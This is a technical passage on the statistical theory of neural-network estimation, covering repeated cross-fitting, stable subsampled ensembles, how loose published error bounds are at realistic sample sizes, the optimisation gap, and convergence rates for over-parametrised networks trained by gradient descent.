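### Instability across random splits

The cross-fitted estimate depends on how the data are randomly divided into folds. This dependence disappears in the limit of large n, but it can matter in a given sample. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend repeating cross-fitting with several random divisions and reporting the median estimate. The squared standard error is then the median, across divisions, of each division's squared standard error plus the squared distance of its estimate from the median estimate.

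Suppose five divisions of the sample give estimates of 1.00, 1.04, 1.10, 1.12 and 1.30, each with a standard error of 0.10. The median estimate is 1.10. Adding the squared standard error to each estimate's squared distance from this median gives 0.0200, 0.0136, 0.0100, 0.0104 and 0.0500. The median of these sums is 0.0136, and its square root, 0.117, is the reported standard error. The outlying estimate of 1.30 has little influence on the median estimate or the reported standard error.

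*Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Jacob, 2020) compares twelve ways of splitting and averaging in simulations. The target is the treatment effect as a function of the inputs, which is harder to estimate than the average effect. The accuracy of all four estimation methods depended heavily on how the analyst split the data. Among the procedures that split the data, cross-fitting with the median over many divisions had the lowest mean squared error.

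Some of these procedures use data much less efficiently than five-fold cross-fitting. Jacob notes that with 500 subjects, five folds leave 400 for training. If each of four nuisance functions needs its own fold, each gets only 125. The objection that networks need a lot of data is much stronger against such designs.

The study combined linear models, the lasso, random forests and boosted trees, but included no neural networks. A trained network also depends on its random starting weights, which affect the estimate even without sample splitting. Repeating the whole procedure averages over both the random splits and the starting weights, but requires training many more networks.

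### Stable fits and subsampled ensembles

An analyst can also avoid sample splitting without restricting the function class if the fit is stable, meaning that removing one subject from the training data barely changes it. Let s be the typical change in μ̂ at a subject's own inputs when we leave that subject out, and let r be the L2 error of μ̂. The sketch below shows why s matters for the double-dipping term.

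1. Replace each μ̂(Xᵢ) by the value from a fit without subject i. This changes the average of (μ̂ - μ)(1 - T/π) by at most order s.
2. Each new summand has mean zero, because the fit no longer depends on Tᵢ.
3. The summands for two subjects i and j are correlated only through the effect of each subject on the other's fit. Their covariance is at most of order s², if removing a subject also changes the fit at other subjects' inputs by at most order s.

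The double-dipping term is therefore of order r/√n + s, and it is negligible if s is much smaller than 1/√n. The network that passes through its training outcomes does not meet this condition, because removing a treated subject moves the fit at that subject's inputs by about the size of the noise.

An ensemble can be stable even if its members are not. Suppose we average the predictions of many networks, each trained on m subjects drawn at random without replacement from the n. Each subject appears in a fraction m/n of the subsamples. If the outputs lie between -2M and 2M, removing one subject changes the average prediction by at most 4Mm/n. This is much smaller than 1/√n if m is much smaller than √n. With a million subjects, each network could then train on at most a few hundred.

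This restriction makes the individual networks inaccurate. Their L2 error is larger than order m^(-1/2), the fastest rate possible even for a simple parametric model, and m^(-1/2) exceeds n^(-1/4) for such small m. The error bounds for single networks therefore cannot establish the product condition if both nuisance functions are estimated with such ensembles. Averaging reduces the variance of the predictions, so the ensemble may be accurate enough if each network has little bias, but this needs a separate proof. In a randomised experiment the propensity score is known and the ensemble only has to be consistent, so the restriction on m matters much less.

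### When the data also choose the question

Splitting also helps when the quantity of interest depends on the data. A retailer may use an experiment to learn which customers should receive a catalogue, then want a confidence interval for the profit from that rule. If the retailer uses the same customers for both steps, the estimated profit is too optimistic, for the same reason that the smallest held-out loss among many networks is too low.

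Farrell and colleagues recommend sample splitting here. The analyst learns the rule on one part of the data and applies Theorem 3 to the other part, where the rule is fixed. The interval is then valid for the profit from the learned rule. It is valid for the profit from the best possible rule only under further assumptions, because the learned rule may not be the best one.

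## The bounds at realistic sample sizes and for networks trained by gradient descent

Farrell and colleagues show that, with probability close to one, the squared L2 error of fully connected networks is at most C n^(-β/(β+d)) log⁸ n, where C is a constant. This bound tends to zero as n grows, but log⁸ n is so large at ordinary sample sizes that the bound is uninformative.

### Putting numbers into the rate

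If C = 1 and the function's smoothness β equals its number of inputs d, the bound is log⁸ n/√n. For n = 10,000, log n is about 9.21 and log⁸ n is about 52 million. Dividing by √n = 100 gives a bound of about 518,000.

More data at first make the bound larger. It peaks at 1.4 million when log n = 16, which is about 8.9 million observations. It falls below 1 once

log n > 16 log(log n),

which happens when log n passes 67.4, or n passes 1.8 × 10²⁹. With M = 1 the squared error can never exceed 9, and the bound drops below 9 at about 5 × 10²⁶ observations. Rougher functions need even more data. For β = 2 the bound falls below 1 at about 10⁴⁹ observations with four inputs and 10¹¹⁷ with ten.

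All eight logarithms come from the proof, and we can trace them through the complexity term WL log W · log n/n:

- The width contains a factor log² n, and the number of weights per layer is its square, which gives four logarithms.
- The depth is of order log n and enters twice, once in W and once in the pseudo-dimension.
- The factor log W gives one more, and the conversion from pseudo-dimension to covers gives the last.

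The exponent β/(β+d) also comes from the proof technique. No method can improve on the minimax rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)), which is 0.0022 for β = d and n = 10,000, or avoid the term γ/n for the failure probability.

Other theorems come closer to the minimax rate. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximately Low-Dimensional Manifolds* (Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error of networks with fixed width and growing depth. *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) proves a bound with no logarithm. In the table, every constant is 1 and β = d again.

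| Theorem | Bound | Value at n = 10,000 | Stays below 1 from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues | n^(-1/2) log⁸ n | 518,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Kohler and Langer | n^(-2/3) log⁶ n | 1,315 | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| Jiao and colleagues | n^(-2/3) log⁵ n | 143 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Schmidt-Hieber | n^(-2/3) log³ n | 1.7 | 42,000 |
| Nagler | n^(-2/3) | 0.0022 | any n above 1 |

### How the last logarithm disappears

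Like Yarotsky, Nagler divides the input cube into K^d cells and approximates f₀ by a Taylor polynomial in each. The network stores the coefficients of these polynomials in its weights. Earlier constructions stored each coefficient separately, using on the order of log K digits per coefficient. Because the coefficients of a smooth function change little from one cell to the next, Nagler's network stores only higher-order differences between neighbouring coefficients, each in a single digit, and adds them up to recover the coefficients.

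All weights are at most 1 in absolute value, so the class has a finite cover. When the class approximates to within ε, its metric entropy at scale ε is of order ε^(-d/β). Up to a constant, this is the smallest metric entropy possible for a class that approximates every β-smooth function to within ε. Applying an oracle inequality of Ou and Bölcskei to this class gives an expected squared error of order n^(-2β/(2β+d)) under normal noise.

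We can also insert Nagler's cover into the high-probability bound derived earlier from Schmidt-Hieber's proof, after adding a constant to all functions to make them non-negative. With probability at least 1 - e^(-γ), the squared error of the empirical risk minimiser is then at most a constant times (n^(-2β/(2β+d)) + γ/n). Taking γ = n^(d/(2β+d)) gives the exact minimax rate with failure probability exp(-n^(d/(2β+d))).

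For some target functions, a better proof cannot remove the logarithmic factors from the bound. *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the minimax rate for analytic functions of d inputs, which equal their Taylor series near every point, is (log n)^d/n. For n = 10,000 this is 0.0085 with two inputs and 0.72 with four. With ten inputs it is about 440,000, so the formula can describe the error only at much larger sample sizes.

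### Constants

The table leaves out the constants, which can matter as much as the logarithms. The leading term of the explicit bound derived earlier is 41M²(log(4N) + γ)/n. For the network with 25 parameters and n = 10,000, this term equals 2.2, although the squared error cannot exceed 1 when all functions lie between 0 and 1. The term falls below 1 at about 23,000 observations. A linear regression with 25 coefficients and the same noise has an expected squared error of 0.0025 at n = 10,000. Schmidt-Hieber did not try to minimise constants and suggests that networks may adapt to structure at a fast rate but with constants large enough to give poor results in small samples.

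The number of inputs enters the constants too. Many earlier approximation results contain a factor a^d with a ≥ 2. Jiao and colleagues give the example of a genomic data set with 20,531 inputs and 801 observations, for which even 2^d has more than 6,000 digits. They replace this factor with a polynomial in d. For β = 2 and functions with values and first derivatives at most B₀, their approximation error is at most

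72 B₀ d² (ab)^(-4/d),

outside thin strips at the edges of the grid cells, where a scales the width of the network and b its depth. With ten inputs the constant is 7,200 B₀, compared with about 320 million for the earlier bound on which they built.

The polynomial constant is still large. With four inputs the bound is 1,152 B₀/(ab). A network that always returns zero has an error of at most B₀, so the bound is informative only if ab exceeds 1,152. Even with a = b = 1, the prescribed network has 252 layers of 7,296 units and about 13 billion parameters.

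In the genomic example, improving the constant cannot help, because the minimax rate for β = 2 is 801^(-4/20535), or 0.999, so 801 observations reduce the error by a tenth of a percent. Only extra structure can improve the rate. If the inputs lie exactly on a surface of dimension 5, the rate falls to 0.05, but the bound of Jiao and colleagues also has a factor proportional to d, which raises it to about 1,000 before other constants.

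### The optimisation gap

The bounds so far apply to a network that minimises the training loss, or nearly does, and training does not reliably find one. Δₙ is the expected difference between the trained network's training loss and that of the minimiser. Once Δₙ is large enough, it determines the order of the expected squared error. For networks with a suitable depth L and number of non-zero weights, Schmidt-Hieber's threshold is a constant times φₙ L log² n, where φₙ is the statistical rate. Below this threshold, the expected squared error is at most of order φₙ L log² n.

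The error can be as large as Δₙ, since a poorly trained network can be far from f₀. It cannot be much smaller than Δₙ because of the limit on overfitting. Suppose the training loss of f̂ exceeds the minimum by Δ on a given sample. As before, let λ = log(4N) + γ, and ignore the rounding to the cover.

1. Every network in the class has a training loss at most 2λ/n below that of f₀, because fitting the noise gains little in a class of limited size.
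2. The training loss of f̂ is therefore at least Δ - 2λ/n above that of f₀.
3. If f̂ has an average squared gap q̂ to f₀ at the training inputs, its training loss is at most 2q̂ + 2λ/n above that of f₀.

Hence q̂ ≥ Δ/2 - 2λ/n. If β = 2, d = 4 and n = 10,000, the minimax rate is 0.01 before logarithms, but a network whose training loss stays 0.5 above the minimum has a squared error of order 0.5. In the high-probability upper bound, a gap of Δ only adds 4Δ to the right-hand side.

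An analyst cannot observe Δₙ, because computing it requires the global minimum. The training loss is an upper bound on the gap to the global minimum, but with standard normal noise it is usually close to 1. Schmidt-Hieber sketches a way to control Δₙ using a heuristic from spin-glass physics, which suggests that the loss at every local minimum lies in a narrow band above the global minimum. If this were proved, the width of the band would bound Δₙ for every method that reaches a local minimum.

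### More parameters than observations

Networks used in practice often have more parameters than there are training observations. The image classifier AlexNet has 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images, so W/n is 50, and the bound multiplies this ratio by the depth and logarithmic factors. The theorem of Farrell and colleagues excludes such networks, and Schmidt-Hieber's covers them only if few parameters are non-zero. Jiao and colleagues require n to be at least half the pseudo-dimension.

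Gradient descent can drive the training loss of these large networks to zero, which makes Δₙ zero, but the minimiser may still be a poor estimate. Kohler and Krzyżak (2019), in *Over-parametrized deep neural networks do not generalize well*, prove that training can bring networks with sigmoidal activation to the global minimum of the training loss, and that the resulting estimates do not reach the minimax rate for smooth functions.

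Yet some networks with zero training error predict well. In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) trained a network with 110 layers and 1.7 million parameters on the 50,000 labelled training images of CIFAR-10. It made no training errors and misclassified 5.8% of the test images. The two findings are compatible because image labels contain little noise, whereas a regression network with zero training loss reproduces the noise in every outcome. A theory of such networks needs a property other than size to distinguish good fits from bad ones.

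### Gradient descent from a random start

One such property is that the weights stay close to their starting values. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler, 2025) studies K small networks with logistic units, computed in parallel and combined linearly. The output weights start at zero. The weights between hidden layers are drawn uniformly between two constants, and the input weights are drawn uniformly with size up to order n^(1/(2β+d)) log n. Gradient descent then updates every weight, taking on the order of K³/log n steps with a step size of order 1/(nK³). For every ε > 0, the expected squared error is at most of order n^(-2β/(2β+d)+ε).

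The proof handles all three sources of error at once.

1. **Approximation.** With very many random subnetworks, some are close to the ones that a good approximation of f₀ needs. There are many near-copies of each, so the approximation can spread a coefficient c over m copies. Their squared output weights then sum to c²/m instead of c². A good weight vector w\* therefore lies very close to the starting point w₀.
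2. **Optimisation.** Near w₀ the network is almost linear in its weights, and the training loss of a linear model is convex. In the version for dependent data by Kohler and colleagues, the training loss after T steps of size s is at most

   Rₙ(w\*) + (5bc + 1/(2sT)) ‖w\* - w₀‖² + Rₙ(w₀)/T,

   where b bounds the outcomes and c measures the departure from linearity.
3. **Estimation.** The weights remain bounded during training, so the trained network stays in a class whose cover does not depend on the number of neurons.

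In this argument, gradient descent only has to match the training loss of one good network w\* near the initialisation, rather than find the global minimum. This is easier to prove, and it avoids the problem of Δₙ because the comparison is with w\* instead of the best fit to the noise.

In August 2026, Kohler and colleagues extended the result to a single wide network. Before training, they prune it at random, keeping only r incoming connections to each neuron in the second and later hidden layers. The step size starts at 1/n, and the algorithm halves it until the loss falls by at least half the step size times the squared length of the gradient, or until it reaches a fixed minimum. Training stops when the step sizes add up to 1. The expected error has the minimax exponent without the ε, but with an extra factor of (log n)^(4dL+3).

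Kohler and Krzyżak (2023), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, treat ReLU networks with a related method. After each gradient descent step, they project the weights back into a region around the initial weights. Their convergence rate is slower, which they attribute to their bound on the estimation error.

| | Kohler, logistic | Kohler and colleagues, pruned | Kohler and Krzyżak, ReLU |
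|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input weights | Up to order n^(1/(2β+d)) log n | Up to order n^(1/(2β+d)) log n | Between -n and n |
| Step size | Order 1/(nK³) | At most 1/n, chosen from the data | 1/(K²n²) |
| Number of steps | Order K³/log n | Until the step sizes add up to 1 | K²n² |
| Rate | n^(-2β/(2β+d)+ε) | n^(-2β/(2β+d)) (log n)^(4dL+3) | n^(-β/(2β+d)) log⁵ n |
| Size needed for β = d = 1 | K above n¹⁸⁶ | Width above n²⁶ | K above every power of n |

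The sizes in the first two columns are polynomial in n, but no computer could hold such networks, since n¹⁸⁶ is 10³⁷² with 100 observations. The logarithmic factor in the pruned theorem is also much larger than that of Farrell and colleagues. For β = 2 and d = 4, L must be at least 3 and the factor is log⁵¹ n. With C = 1, the bound falls below 1 at about 10²⁸⁸ observations.

All three theorems bound the expected error. In the proof for pruned networks, the random start is good enough except with probability of order n^c exp(-(log n)²), for some constant c. This probability is smaller than every power of 1/n but larger than exp(-n^a). A wider network would reduce the probability.

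Training the inner layers also matters little in these theorems. Kohler remarks that the same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the output weights and the inner weights stay at their random starting values. In the ReLU paper, Kohler and Krzyżak conclude that the random start and the large size matter, "not the gradient descent". The networks thus behave like a linear model whose features are a huge number of random functions.

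The method works with far fewer neurons than the theorem requires. Kohler and colleagues tested it on a function of one input, with r = 8 and 2,000 neurons in each of four layers, whereas their width condition would require more than n^32,778 neurons. They held out 20% of the data to choose the range of the input weights and the stopping time. The table gives the median squared L2 error over 50 samples in the noisier of their two settings.

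| Method | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned network | 0.0086 | 0.0056 | 0.0035 |
| Standard network, 3 hidden layers | 0.0136 | 0.0067 | 0.0037 |
| Standard network, 5 hidden layers | 0.0146 | 0.0075 | 0.0039 |
| Smoothing spline | 0.0076 | 0.0053 | 0.0033 |

The error of the pruned network falls roughly like n^(-0.65), close to the rate n^(-2/3) for β = d = 1. This only weakly supports the theory, since there are only three sample sizes and the test function has a jump, which violates the smoothness assumption.

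### Bounds that depend on the trained network

Li and Xu measure complexity at the network that training actually returns. They fix a probability distribution over networks, the prior, before seeing the data. The pointwise dimension of a network f at radius ε is

log(1/π(f, ε)),

where π(f, ε) is the prior probability of drawing a network within ε of f. If the prior is uniform over the N centres of a cover, this is at most log N for every network in the class. A prior that puts more weight on some regions gives a smaller value to the networks there.

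With probability at least 1 - δ, every network f in the class satisfies

test loss - training loss ≤ C√((d(f) + log(1/δ))/n),

up to a term of order log log n, where d(f) is a complexity that depends on f. For fully connected networks, d(f) is roughly a sum over layers of (units in this layer + units in the previous layer) × (effective dimension of the previous layer's outputs). The effective dimension counts the directions in which these outputs vary appreciably over the training data. In a network with 4,096 units in most layers, trained on images of handwritten digits, the effective dimension in the last few layers was between 12 and 15.

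This complexity can fall as networks grow. Li and Xu call their version the Riemannian dimension and report it for image classifiers of increasing depth.

| Network | Parameters | Parameter-counting measure (WL log W) | Riemannian dimension | Test error minus training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 269,000 | 67 million | 8.8 million | 0.075 |
| ResNet-32 | 463,000 | 193 million | 10.0 million | 0.070 |
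| ResNet-56 | 851,000 | 651 million | 5.2 million | 0.064 |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | 2.7 billion | 2.6 million | 0.058 |

Parameter counting ranks the largest network as the worst, whereas the Riemannian dimension correctly ranks it as the best. But the bound is still far too large to guarantee anything about the error. For ResNet-110 with n = 50,000 and C = 1, it is √(2.6 million/50,000), or about 7.2, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The Riemannian dimension would have to be about 170 to match the observed gap, but it exceeds the number of parameters for every network in the table.

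These figures depart from the theorem in two further ways. First, the general theorem measures the effective dimension partly on the unknown input distribution. To use only the training sample, Li and Xu assume that new inputs vary little in directions where the training outputs barely vary, and they leave the proof of this condition as an open problem. They suggest sample splitting as an alternative. Second, they replace a local measure of the network's sensitivity with a product of matrix norms, which does not always give a valid bound. The rate is 1/√n, which is slower than the rate that localisation gives.

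### Two readings of the theory

One view is that these theorems explain rates and should not be expected to give numerical guarantees. In support of this view, successive proofs removed the log⁸ n factor entirely, so the figure of 10²⁹ observations came from a proof and not from the behaviour of networks. The exponents match lower bounds that hold for every method. An analyst can use them to judge how fast the error can fall, how large the network should be and which structure in f₀ would help. Held-out data give a simpler and much tighter numerical guarantee. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 test images that played no part in training or selection certify an error rate to within 0.015 with probability 0.99, for a network of any size.

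On the other reading, the theory describes estimators that nobody computes. Kohler and colleagues make this objection to the least squares theorems, since no one can minimise the training loss exactly. A rate for the minimiser carries over to a trained network only if Δₙ is small, and no one can measure Δₙ. Their own theorems avoid this problem but require impossibly large networks, and in them training the inner layers does not improve the rate.

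The second objection matters most for composite functions, where deep networks have their clearest statistical advantage. Take f₀(x) = h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function with bounded slope. Schmidt-Hieber proves that sparse networks with a small Δₙ reach the rate n^(-2/3), up to logarithms, for any number of inputs, and that wavelet estimators, which combine a fixed set of functions, cannot converge faster than n^(-2/(2+d)). With ten inputs and n = 10,000, the two rates are 0.0022 and 0.22. The theorems on estimating smooth functions by gradient descent give only the slower exponent. Kohler lists the extension to compositions as an open problem, and Kohler and colleagues note that no result is known unless the network or the number of steps grows exponentially with n.
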